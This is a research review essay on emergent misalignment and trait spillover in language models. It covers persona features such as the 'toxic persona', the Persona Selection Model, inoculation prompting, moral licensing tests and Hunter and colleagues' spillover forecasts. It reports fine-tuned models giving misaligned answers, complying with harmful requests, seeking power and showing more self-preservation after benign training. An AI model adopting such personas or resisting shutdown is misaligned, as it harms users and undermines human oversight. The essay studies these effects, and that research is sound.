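In many of these decisions, Alex is tempted to keep something he should give up. In people, moral licensing is most likely when a good deed is followed by a chance to do wrong, though the effect nearly vanishes after correction for unpublished studies. A prediction of licensing based on that literature would have been wrong about the direction of the effect in every model.

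### Whose conduct it was

If a good history works through something like self-image, its effect should depend on Alex having done the deed himself. To test this, La Cava and Tagarelli gave the same deed to somebody else. The effect shrank in four models, so who had acted did matter. But in three models the other person's good deed still made Alex's moral choice more likely, and each kept more than half of the original effect on the log-odds scale. A stranger's kindness gives Alex no credit and is no evidence about his character, so an association between kind deeds and kind choices explains this result better than self-image does.

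Pleasant events with no moral content also shifted the choice in three models. In Gemma 2 9B, their effect was about 40% as large as that of good deeds, so some of the apparent consistency may be a response to cheerful text.

La Cava and Tagarelli also measured how a good history changes a model's activations. They subtracted the average activations after neutral acts from those after good acts, then added the difference while the model answered an item with a neutral history. At the same relative strength in every model, adding the difference made the moral choice up to 17.1 points more likely, and subtracting it made that choice up to 16.4 points less likely. In seven of the eight models, adding the difference had a larger effect than describing a good deed. Under the moral credits account, a better record for Alex should have made the selfish option more likely, but adding the difference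 made it less likely.

These models have between 1 and 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The moral influence on grammar and price ratings was weak in most of the larger recent models, so an effect in small models may not carry over. The model also didn't perform the acts itself. They are stories about a character it was assigned, and it gains nothing if Alex keeps the €30. A closer match to the human experiments would let the model do something good or bad earlier in the same conversation and then offer it a choice that matters to the task it is working on.

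### Characters inside the network

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of conduct trained into the weights. Many researchers explain it by saying that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character that the model had already learned from its training text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. (The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.)

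They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, with only a few of its 2.1 million features active at any moment. They compared how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then added each of these to the original model's activations to see whether it produced misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

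OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the most influential of the ten features the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. The passages of internet text that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a villain in fan fiction.

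The rise in this feature separated misaligned models from aligned ones without error. Some of that accuracy is due to selection, because Wang and colleagues had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models. A more useful result came from training on mixtures of good and bad examples. The feature rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, but the misalignment score stayed at zero until the proportion was higher.

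The ten features do different things, and several concern sarcasm or satire, so the phrase "toxic persona" does not describe them all. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. Models trained on cartoonishly bad advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice. The general idea of a person going bad would not supply this much detail, though Wang and colleagues say they understand only part of how the features relate to behaviour.

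Researchers also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which a grader only scores each answer. Rewarding wrong answers again led to broad misalignment. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned another identity, such as a "bad boy persona". A score carries far less information than a set of examples written by a badly behaved model, so the breadth of the effect probably came from something already in the network.

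### The Persona Selection Model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the general version of this idea, which they credit to many earlier writers. A model first learns to simulate all kinds of characters, because predicting text about people requires it. Later training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what users see. One can forecast the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request, then expecting the Assistant to become more like that character.

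This is a form of inference from evidence, and some invented numbers show how it would work. Suppose that at the start an honest Assistant is a thousand times more probable than a malicious one. Suppose also that an honest programmer leaves a security hole by accident in 10% of programs and a malicious one leaves it in 80%. After $n$ insecure answers that nobody asked for, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})} = \frac{1}{1000} \times \left(\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)^{n}.$$

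After four examples, the malicious character is about four times as probable as the honest one. If the user had asked for the hole, both characters would supply it equally often, so the fraction in brackets would be 1 and the odds would not change.

The calculation correctly predicts the direction of the insecure-code result and of the teaching control, but not the size. It implies that the malicious character would be certain after 6,000 examples, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 20% of the time and still refused openly harmful requests. Training examples evidently do not add up as evidence in the way the calculation assumes, and answering the question that Marks and colleagues recommend asking does not predict how much fine-tuning will change the Assistant.

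The idea that a model plays a character consistent with its training explains some odd results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also says that the United States has 38 states, which fits a character living in the nineteenth century. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

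Other results fit badly with the view that the network is simulating a character, the Assistant. Models sometimes contradict themselves about simple sums, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare the gibberish to changing a character's behaviour by getting the story's author drunk. On this view, the network is still simulating the Assistant but doing it badly. That may be right, but an account that can attribute any strange behaviour to bad simulation is hard to refute. It would explain in the same way why random tokens moved harm scores by 50 points in Li and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues also found that harm falls off with distance after fine-tuning but not under an evil persona prompt, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than call up a character. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour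 the Assistant's character explains.

### Taking the persona out

If misalignment depends on a character the model already has, a model that cannot represent that character should not become misaligned. Nadaf (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Before any fine-tuning, he had the model read the same response twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was careful. Since only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. He repeated this in four domains, including medicine and code, and the differences lay largely along the same few directions.

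Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment that increased with the amount added, up to 45.4%. Removing them only after fine-tuning cut misalignment by about a third, so the directions matter more while the behaviour is forming than afterwards.

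The drop to zero doesn't show that the removal blocked the spread, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice. Its score for giving that advice fell from 0.902 to 0. The removal may have blocked the learning itself, which would have left nothing to spread. The experiment also tested only one model, which had already had assistant training, so it doesn't show that the directions came from the original training text.

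Nadaf also measured something very close to $K$, the dot product that governs spillover in a single training step. He calculated how far the first step of fine-tuning would push the model towards misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code pushed harder when the request was ordinary than when the same code was requested for teaching, as the persona account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. After 375 steps, the models' answers did not match the prediction. Models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on the ordinary-request version. The teaching control therefore did not work in this model, at least at these low rates.

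### Villains on the web

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked what kind of text such features come from. They found similar features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. They then searched for the documents that activated the features most, using a million documents from an open collection of web text because the developers had not published the models' training data. These documents tended to be about villainous characters, domination and the pursuit of harm.

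Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but when a language model rewrote the same content as requests and responses, fine-tuning on the rewritten version reliably did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the structure of the responses or the machine-written phrasing must matter. One explanation, from the Persona Selection Model, is that a villain's speech in a story is evidence about the villain, while a villainous reply to a user's question is evidence about the Assistant. If so, a list of the bad things in a dataset would predict spillover poorly unless it also recorded who does them.

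### Lost inhibition

Training on bad examples might instead remove the restraints that developers add after the first stage of training, as the LessWrong post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues. The post reports that GPT-4o was chatty and warm after the same insecure-code training. Its answers included a promise to make kindness mandatory if it ruled the world, and a description of God in Muslim terms. The original GPT-4o, asked to guess whether a human or a machine had written each answer, rated the fine-tuned model's answers as far more likely to be human. The post compares the lost training to a superego, Freud's name for the part of the mind that restrains the rest.

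The two readings lead to different predictions. If training removes restraint, the model should drift back towards the ordinary mixture of people who write on the internet, most of whom are not nasty. If training strengthens a bad character, the model's answers should be worse than that mixture. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, replied that the post lacked the important comparison with models trained on secure code and on the teaching version. Those models also lose some coherence, so a more human tone might result from any fine-tuning. According to the post itself, its hypothesis does not explain why the secure-code model stays well behaved.

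Wang and colleagues have the most direct evidence against the post's idea that fine-tuning causes misalignment by removing a model's "superego". They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. When they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the standard one. Lost safety training can't explain misalignment in models that never had it. But these models had been trained as helpful assistants, which the post counts as part of the superego, so the evidence against lost assistant training is weaker.

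Vetter and colleagues' results give some support to the lost-inhibition reading, that a bad character may gain influence partly because the usual one weakens. Fine-tuning on bad advice weakened features connected with refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity, and strengthening some of these features again improved misaligned models.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that training a model on insecure code makes its portrayal of any character cruder. They had models answer a questionnaire on moral attitudes while playing 100 different characters. After insecure-code training, GPT-4o chose the two ends of the rating scale for 73% of its answers, up from 19% before, and its repeated answers in the same role agreed less often. Training on secure code had a weaker version of the same effect (48% at the ends), so part of the change comes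 from fine-tuning in general.

### How misaligned models rate themselves

According to self-perception theory, people who notice themselves behaving badly come to think worse of themselves and then behave accordingly. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested something close to the first step of this process in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then fine-tuned them again on correct versions. At each stage the models rated themselves on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest, with no examples of their behaviour in the prompt.

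On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the bad training and fell to 0.19 after the correction. Across 15 models, self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness. However, the trivia models still scored 0.43 for harmfulness after correction and rated themselves at only 0.14. This gap came mainly from the two smaller sizes of GPT-4.1. Scoring harmfulness by the worst of ten answers to each question would widen the gap, but a corrected model's low self-rating is still weak evidence that the correction worked.

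The self-ratings do not show that the models inferred their character from their own behaviour, because training that gives a model a bad character will also make it describe itself as that character would. Self-perception in people requires a person's opinion of themselves to cause later behaviour. An experimenter could test for this in a model by training it only on statements about itself, such as "this assistant is dishonest", and measuring whether it lies more. The Pangolin result suggests that such training would change behaviour, at least for a harmless trait like speaking German.

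### Inoculation and excuses

In inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues ask a model for the bad behaviour during training only. They think this works by making the behaviour unsurprising. Marks and colleagues say the request changes what the answer implies about the Assistant. They compare a child praised for bullying, who learns to bully, with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play, who learns to act.

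An instruction that asks for a bad answer usually makes that answer both expected and innocent, so most results fit both explanations. Nadaf compared an inoculating instruction with a scrambled one of the same length and found that the scrambled version had about a tenth of the effect on the first training step. The wording therefore has to make sense to the network, which also fits both explanations. Nadaf did not check whether the benefit lasted to the end of training. An experimenter could separate the explanations with an instruction that makes the bad answer predictable without excusing it, such as one telling the model that it is secretly harming the user. Tan and colleagues' account predicts that this instruction would still protect the model, while Marks and colleagues' account predicts less protection, because the answer would still be evidence of malice.

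Self-perception theory holds that people learn less about themselves from an act that has an obvious outside reason, such as an order or a payment. Someone whose boss told her to write flawed code for a class has no reason to conclude that she is dishonest. The theory would have predicted the result of the original teaching control, and it may be the most useful idea here from the psychology of moral conduct. It would not have predicted that misaligned answers would reappear in GPT-4.1 when Dubiński and colleagues framed their questions like the training prompts, since an act with an outside reason should leave no misalignment to bring back.

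Moral credentials and inoculation both change how an act looks. People earn moral credentials before the act, and having them makes the act more likely. In inoculation, the excuse comes with the act and limits its effect on later behaviour.

### What licensing would require

Training could produce licensing only if making a good response more likely in one case made it less likely in another. In the formula for a single training step, this happens when $K$ between the two cases is negative. Training on a bad act in one case would then improve the other, so any pair that shows licensing should also show compensation. A positive $K$ gives consistency, in which good training improves the other case and bad training worsens it. This would produce the broad harm that follows narrow bad training. Before any training, a researcher could calculate the sign of $K$ for acts such as giving to charity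 and admitting a mistake, although the formula is only approximate over thousands of steps.

Licensing through the prompt faces a different obstacle. Under the Persona Selection Model, a good deed is evidence that the character is good, which makes consistent behaviour more likely, as MoralLedger found. A model might still reproduce licensing if its training text contains enough people who use past good deeds to excuse bad ones, and a larger model might imitate them more faithfully.

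People may also need a temptation before they license themselves, and a payment such as €30 would not tempt a language model. Training on rewards creates a rough equivalent, because a model that has earned rewards for passing tests tends to pass them by any available means. An experimenter could give such a model a programming task with a loophole, after a conversation in which it had either turned down an easy chance to cheat or done routine work. If it used the loophole more often after turning down the first chance, that would be licensing. The experimenter would also need a version in which another assistant had turned down the chance, since in MoralLedger a stranger's good deed was often enough to change the choice.

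## Forecasting a network's spillover from human psychology

Psychologists have spent decades measuring which traits go together in people. Narcissistic people, for example, are more likely to want power. If language models take their characters from human writing, the same correlations might predict which other propensities will rise when training raises one. In October 2026 Hunter and colleagues tested this by using human trait correlations to make numerical forecasts of spillover, then comparing the forecasts with measured spillover. Nobody seems to have published a reply yet.

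### The experiment

Hunter and colleagues chose 24 propensities. Many have a counterpart in people, such as narcissism, spitefulness, power-seeking, agreeableness, neuroticism, cooperation and a taste for risk. Some concern moral outlook, such as a preference for rules over outcomes, or style of thought, such as certainty. Others, such as claiming to be sentient or superintelligent, make sense mainly for an AI.

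Each propensity had 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions. Every question came with two reference answers, one showing the trait strongly and one weakly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of them. An answer written to sound narcissistic may also sound unkind, so the researchers scored each answer on all the other traits and replaced questions whose two answers also differed on several of them.

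They raised each propensity in four ways: a system prompt that asked for the trait, eight examples of it in the prompt, fine-tuning on the 50 training answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded by a judge's score for the trait. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its version without assistant training (Qwen3.5-9B-Base), and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four methods.

The researchers excluded 24 of 240 runs because the chosen trait barely changed. Fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness, care for users or care for animals in either assistant model, probably because both already scored high on these traits. The study therefore provides much less evidence about teaching kindness than about teaching vices.

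### One cell of the spillover table

For every trained trait $A$ and measured trait $B$, the researchers calculated the spillover $S(A \to B)$. A judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, first discarded test answers that gave no evidence about $B$, then scored the rest from 0 to 100. If a typical score is $s_0$ before training and $s_1$ afterwards, then

$$S(A \to B) = \frac{1}{\sigma_B}\left[\operatorname{logit}\!\left(\frac{s_1+0.5}{101}\right) - \operatorname{logit}\!\left(\frac{s_0+0.5}{101}\right)\right], \qquad \operatorname{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

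The full calculation averages the logits over all the test questions for $B$. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, where a few points can be a large change. $\sigma_B$, the standard deviation of the logits for that trait, keeps traits with widely scattered scores from dominating.

Suppose that fine-tuning a model to flatter its users raises its power-seeking score from 20 to 40 on every question. The fractions are 20.5/101 = 0.203 and 40.5/101 = 0.401, and their logits are -1.37 and -0.40. Dividing the difference of 0.97 by an invented $\sigma_B$ of 2 gives a spillover of 0.48, about half a standard deviation. A rise from 2 to 22 is also 20 points, but it would give a spillover of 1.21, because a trait that was almost absent has become noticeable.

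Across the successful runs, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the trained one. Runs that changed the trained trait more also tended to change the others more.

### Turning human correlations into a forecast

Personality psychologists place people on a few broad dimensions. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A rival scheme, HEXACO, adds honesty-humility, and the Dark Tetrad consists of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. Hunter and colleagues matched each propensity to the nearest of these traits, then listed pairs that correlate in people. Honesty-humility, for instance, correlates at about -0.40 with narcissism, so training a model to be honest and humble should make it less narcissistic.

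The list covers only 27 of the 276 pairs that 24 propensities can form. To fill in the rest, Claude Opus 5.5 gave each propensity hand-picked loadings on six factors, such as a dark factor, neuroticism and empathy. With $\ell_A$ for the loadings of trait $A$ and $r_A$ for a reliability weight, which is lower for traits with weak human counterparts, the forecast is

$$\hat{S}(A \to B) = 0.8\,\cos(\ell_A, \ell_B)\, r_A\, r_B.$$

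For honesty-humility and narcissism, which both have full reliability, the forecast is -0.60, so the cosine must be -0.75. The formula is symmetric in $A$ and $B$, so narcissism training should lower honesty-humility by exactly as much as honesty-humility training lowers narcissism.

Much of this forecast from human psychology is the judgement of a language model, Claude, which could read the test questions and the judge's instructions but not the results. Some entries on the list are also not based on human data. For example, one reason given for linking self-preservation to power-seeking is instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay running and gain power.

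### The scores

The table shows how well each forecast ranked the measured effects of fine-tuning across the three models, leaving out the effect on the trained trait itself.

| Forecast | What it requires | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The reverse effect, of $B$ on $A$ | Fine-tuning for the other trait | 0.18 |
| The model's own prediction | Asking the model | 0.24 |
| Human trait correlations | Published research and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.32 |
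| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | Three training runs per model | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with no theory | Asking Claude | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | One training run per trait | 0.42 |
| Average drift | Fine-tuning the same model for the other traits | 0.58 |
| System prompt asking for the trait | No training | 0.58 |
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | One training run per trait on each | 0.71 |

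Human trait correlations predicted spillover a little less well than Claude's unaided guesses and much less well than a system prompt. Hunter and colleagues estimated that the human forecast captured roughly half the predictable signal, because the three models' own results correlated with each other at only 0.69. That estimate is generous, since the squared correlations give the share of variation in ranks explained, which is about 10% for the human forecast and 48% for another model's results. By that measure, the human forecast captures closer to a fifth of what another model's results would.

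An explicit list of human correlations added nothing to Claude's unaided guesses, but those guesses may already draw on human psychology, because a model trained on human writing probably expects narcissists to seek power without being told. Claude also tried seven other instructions, including to reason from personas or from the geometry of activations, and scored between 0.21 and 0.35. Repeated runs with no theory ranged from 0.29 to 0.35, so 0.32 is within the noise.

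Other language models are also poor at this kind of forecast. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a model on a particular dataset would increase a fault such as deception or flattery. A forecaster's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case where the fault appeared above one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that read examples from the dataset scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45.

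### Drift

The average-drift forecast does not take into account which trait was trained. To predict how fine-tuning for flattery will change power-seeking, it takes the average change in power-seeking after fine-tuning the same model for each of the other traits. The prediction would be almost the same if the model were fine-tuned for spitefulness or care for animals instead. The forecast's score of 0.58 means that much of the spillover depends on the model and the measured trait, and hardly at all on the trained trait.

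In Qwen3.5-9B, the typical fine-tuning run increased claims to be sentient (0.72) and compliance with harmful requests (0.56), and reduced care for the user (-0.99). The model was moving back towards its base version, and across the 24 traits its drift had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant model. The correlation fell to 0.72 after Hunter and colleagues allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. They suggest that arbitrary fine-tuning undoes some of the assistant training, which is close to the lost-inhibition account of emergent misalignment.

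Fine-tuning on neutral examples moved the same three traits in the same directions, but by only 0.15, 0.15 and -0.34. The rest must come from something the trait datasets have in common, perhaps that their answers all display some trait in an exaggerated form. The model that writes the examples also has an effect. In an earlier version of the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on neutral answers written by other models and shifted towards the writer's propensities. The correlation between the shift and those propensities was 0.90 when Qwen3-8B was the writer and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini, but only 0.38 for Nemotron, which was no better than chance.

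Correlations across people contain nothing like drift, since they reflect how people differ and not how training changes them. Yet drift may be a general feature of changing networks. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models by adding a direction to their activations, without changing their weights. They steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and measured the effects on 67 behaviours in total. The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour they measured.

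Chen and colleagues' best forecaster, which scored 0.80, also relied on general tendencies. It combined how often a fault had appeared in other fine-tuning runs, how often the model showed it before fine-tuning, and a language model's ratings of how strongly the data pushed towards that fault and towards misbehaviour in general. Of the two ratings, it used almost only the one for general misbehaviour. A forecaster can evidently do fairly well without information about which faults occur together, at least when every trait being forecast is a fault and the task is only to predict whether it appears.

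### Where the human forecast works

The human forecast can predict which kind of training will raise power-seeking most, but drift can't. Hunter and colleagues took one measured trait at a time and compared the forecast effects of all the trained traits on it with the actual effects. The rank correlations were between 0.49 and 0.71 for effects on narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests. Drift could not have produced these correlations because it is nearly constant for any one measured trait. The two forecasts seem to capture different parts of the spillover, and combining them would probably work better than using either alone.

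Among the pairs of traits that correlate most strongly in people, the overall score was 0.41. That is better than 0.32, as expected if human data help, but it covers only 58 cells and is still below the score of a system prompt.

### Where it fails

The forecast is nearly useless for effects on traits that have no clear human counterpart. The rank correlation was -0.14 for self-preservation, 0.12 for reasoning by expected value and 0.17 for caring about aesthetics. The failure on self-preservation matters most for safety, because benign training raised that trait more often than any other concerning one. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10.

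In people, cooperation goes with kindness, so cooperation training was expected to make models more agreeable and less willing to help with harm. Instead, it lowered agreeableness and care for the user (both by 0.52), raised compliance with harmful requests (by 0.84) and made the models more punitive (by 0.62). Part of this may be drift, since Qwen3.5-9B becomes more compliant and less caring towards the user after most kinds of fine-tuning. The human trait may also be a poor match for the trained propensity, because a model that has learned to go along with people may go along with harmful requests as well.

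Some effects were much stronger in one direction than the other, which a symmetric forecast cannot predict. Honesty training lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly the forecast 0.60, but narcissism training lowered honesty by only 0.08. Spitefulness training raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, whereas training for narcissism or power-seeking barely changed spitefulness. The forecast scored 0.63 for the effects of spitefulness on other traits and -0.26 for the effects of other traits on spitefulness.

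The formula for a single training step allows the effects in the two directions to differ in size, but it gives them the same sign. Ong and colleagues found that the signs can also differ, at least under steering. Of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. A correlation is the same in both directions, so a table of correlations cannot predict the signs of both effects.

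After reinforcement learning, the effect of $B$ on $A$ predicted the effect of $A$ on $B$ quite well (0.56), so a symmetric table may suit reinforcement learning better than it suits fine-tuning.

The forecast also overstated the size of the effects, even when it ranked them correctly. Where it predicted a change of at least 0.25, the typical observed change was about 63% as large. It missed some large effects altogether, such as a drop of 2.2 in agreeableness after training for certainty.

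### Three factors

Psychologists derived the dimensions of human personality using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that would explain why many measurements rise and fall together. Hunter and colleagues applied it to 19 of the 24 propensities in their models, treating each altered version of a model as one survey respondent. Each model had between 73 and 89 altered versions.

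Three factors accounted for about half of the variation. The traits with the strongest links to each were:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, taste for risk and power-seeking;
- agreeableness and care for the user, with punitiveness at the opposite end;
- honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

All three factors appeared in each of the three models. Psychologists compare factors with a congruence coefficient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.85 is the usual threshold for treating two factors as the same. Each model's factors had coefficients of at least 0.92 with the average of the other two models' factors, while 95% of the coefficients from shuffled data were below 0.58.

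The match between models is impressive, but they all learned from the same examples. If an answer meant to show narcissism also sounded power-hungry, every model would have learned the same combination. The count of three factors is also uncertain, since the usual statistical test suggested four for Nemotron, and one or two when the analysis used only ordinary fine-tuning runs.

The factors partly resemble human ones. Narcissism goes with power-seeking, and kindness opposes punitiveness. In people, however, honesty-humility is close to the opposite of the dark traits, while in the models it mainly forms its own factor. Spitefulness, which psychologists count among the dark traits, goes with low agreeableness in the models, not with narcissism.

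The factors are also hard to find inside the network. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Qwen model, Hunter and colleagues recorded how fine-tuning for each trait shifted the activations. The two shifts in each of the 276 pairs pointed in broadly similar directions, and a component common to all the shifts made up about half the length of each. After the researchers removed this component, traits that behaved as opposites were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs.

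### The argument for human forecasts

Forecasts from human psychology rely on three premises, each partly true: models learn from human text, that text reflects the structure of human traits, and training moves models along that structure. If all three hold, traits that go together in people should rise together in a trained model.

Models learn from human writing, which describes machines as well as people. The web has many stories in which machines become conscious and refuse to let anyone switch them off. A model trained on these stories might well connect sentience with self-preservation, the link that Hunter and colleagues found. A reader of science fiction could have forecast this link, but no one could have forecast it from personality research, because people do not differ in whether they claim to be sentient.

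The kind of text a model is trained on affects its personality in ways that are hard to predict. According to *Experiences Build Characters* (2026), further training on different kinds of text shifts a model's scores on the Big Five personality traits. A model trained on mathematical text, which is full of instructions, became more agreeable but no more extraverted. The paper's explanation is that instructions teach a model to treat reasoning as a cooperative activity. That is reasonable, but the instructions could have explained a domineering model just as easily.

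The history of personality psychology gives some support to the premise that text carries the structure of human traits. Psychologists looked for the main dimensions of personality in the words people use to describe character, on the theory that a language develops words for the differences that matter to its speakers. But text records what people believe about traits as well as how traits are distributed. As with the halo effect, people may think good qualities go together more closely than they do, and a model would learn this belief along with the actual correlations. If so, a novelist's sense of which vices go together might forecast spillover better than measured correlations between traits.

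*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared base models with models that had been through alignment training, the stage that makes them behave as assistants. The trained models' answers to personality questionnaires were more stable, and their traits correlated more strongly, in a more human-like pattern. Some of the human-like structure therefore comes from alignment training, or at least appears only after it. The paper also reports that models' self-reports often don't match their behavior, which limits what questionnaires can tell us about how models act.

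### Whether training moves models along human traits

The test most similar to Hunter and colleagues' is in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* by Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026). They gave 318 people questionnaires and tasks to find out how narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism relate to empathy, moral choices and lying. They then fine-tuned seven models on answers to psychologists' questionnaires, with as few as 36 examples for a trait, and tested the models with a different questionnaire and some of the same tasks.

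Several results match the human profile. The dark models had less emotional empathy and accepted harm more often in moral dilemmas. Models trained for narcissism became better at understanding other people's feelings and told more lies for gain, and both traits were also associated with narcissism in the human participants. The narcissism match is weaker than it looks because the statistical model fitted to the human data predicted new people's narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average.

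The training also failed to separate the three traits. On a five-point scale, models trained for narcissism rose by 1.04 in narcissism, 1.08 in Machiavellianism and 1.20 in psychopathy. Whichever trait they were trained for, the models ended up scoring highest on Machiavellianism, partly because they had started higher on it. Human dark traits correlate, but we wouldn't expect a change in one to change the other two just as much. The pattern looks more like a general shift towards bad character.

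Another case fits either reading. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model trained on unsafe data. The model scored low on all three dark traits until the system prompt included a made-up word from its training, and then all three rose to near the top of the scale. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell and neuroticism rose, and those three changes do go together in people.

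Psychologists call that last cluster stability, and they group extraversion and openness as plasticity. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, tested whether 13 models follow this "Big Two" pattern. They pushed one Big Five trait up or down by adding a direction for it to a model's activations, then checked whether linked traits moved as they do in people. The pattern held in 46% of cases, and no model showed the full pattern. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together in 10 models, but in only one did neuroticism and conscientiousness move in opposite directions, as they do in people.

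The 46% result is hard to judge because the chance rate is unknown. A case counted only if four separate correlations all had the right sign. Chance would produce this 6% of the time if the signs were independent coin tosses, and 50% of the time if they always agreed. The actual chance rate is presumably somewhere in between, so the models may follow human structure somewhat or hardly at all.

Forecasts from human psychology did better in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), which examined how personality traits affect models' performance on standard tests. Psychological research suggests, for example, that openness should help with flexible thinking and neuroticism should hurt performance. The predicted direction was correct in 14 of 19 comparisons. Random guessing would do at least as well only about 3% of the time if the comparisons were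 independent, but eight of them concern openness, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

Ong and colleagues' results suggest a different structure. One dimension, from long, helpful elaboration to terseness, explained about 64% of the variation in the side effects they measured. This is partly because many of the behaviours they chose to measure concern the style of an answer. Even so, whether to write at length or briefly is a central question for an assistant, though a minor one in human personality.

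### Changing one person

Even if all three premises held, human correlations might be the wrong evidence. They come from comparing different people at one time, whereas fine-tuning changes one model. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but anyone who tries to type faster than usual will make more. Similarly, narcissists may tend to seek power because of their upbringing, so a treatment that made one man less narcissistic could leave his ambition unchanged. Lulla and colleagues' comparison has the same problem because it compares differences among 318 people with changes within a model.

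This objection doesn't hold if fine-tuning works as the Persona Selection Model describes, by making the Assistant more like some other character. Fine-tuning would then resemble replacing one person with another rather than changing one person, so differences between people would be the right evidence. For example, replacing an average person with one who is a standard deviation more narcissistic should lower honesty and humility by about 0.4 standard deviations.

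That reply implies that, with a correlation of -0.4, choosing a more honest person should lower narcissism as much as choosing a person who is more narcissistic by the same amount lowers honesty. Hunter and colleagues instead found that honesty training greatly lowered narcissism, while narcissism training had almost no effect on honesty. Their training runs differed in strength, so the two effects need not have been equal, but narcissism training should still have lowered honesty noticeably if the model had simply become a more narcissistic character. The reply also doesn't easily explain why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave different results, since both aimed at the same trait and should have selected much the same character.

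Researchers could have one model play several hundred characters and correlate the traits across them. The resulting table would show which traits the model has learned to associate. If fine-tuning works by selecting among characters the model can already play, this table should forecast spillover better than one built from data on people.

### What the study leaves untested

Hunter and colleagues tested correlations between personality traits, not a generalization gradient, a halo effect or moral licensing, so a score of 0.32 doesn't show how well those would predict spillover. Each would make different predictions for the same table. A gradient would need a distance between the training questions for one trait and the test questions for another, which can be measured from the network's activations. A halo effect would predict that training any good trait raises every other good one.

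If networks showed licensing, training in some good traits would raise bad ones, and some results look like this. Training in virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56, and training in rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57. But these were among the largest such effects in a table with more than a thousand cells, and drift may account for part of them. To support a claim of licensing, a researcher would have to predict which good traits raise bad ones, then find the effect after subtracting drift.

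Each combination of trait, method and model was run only once, so each result may partly reflect chance, which lowers every forecast's score. Training used only 50 examples per trait, compared with 6,000 in the insecure-code experiment. Longer training might make the trained trait matter more and drift matter less.

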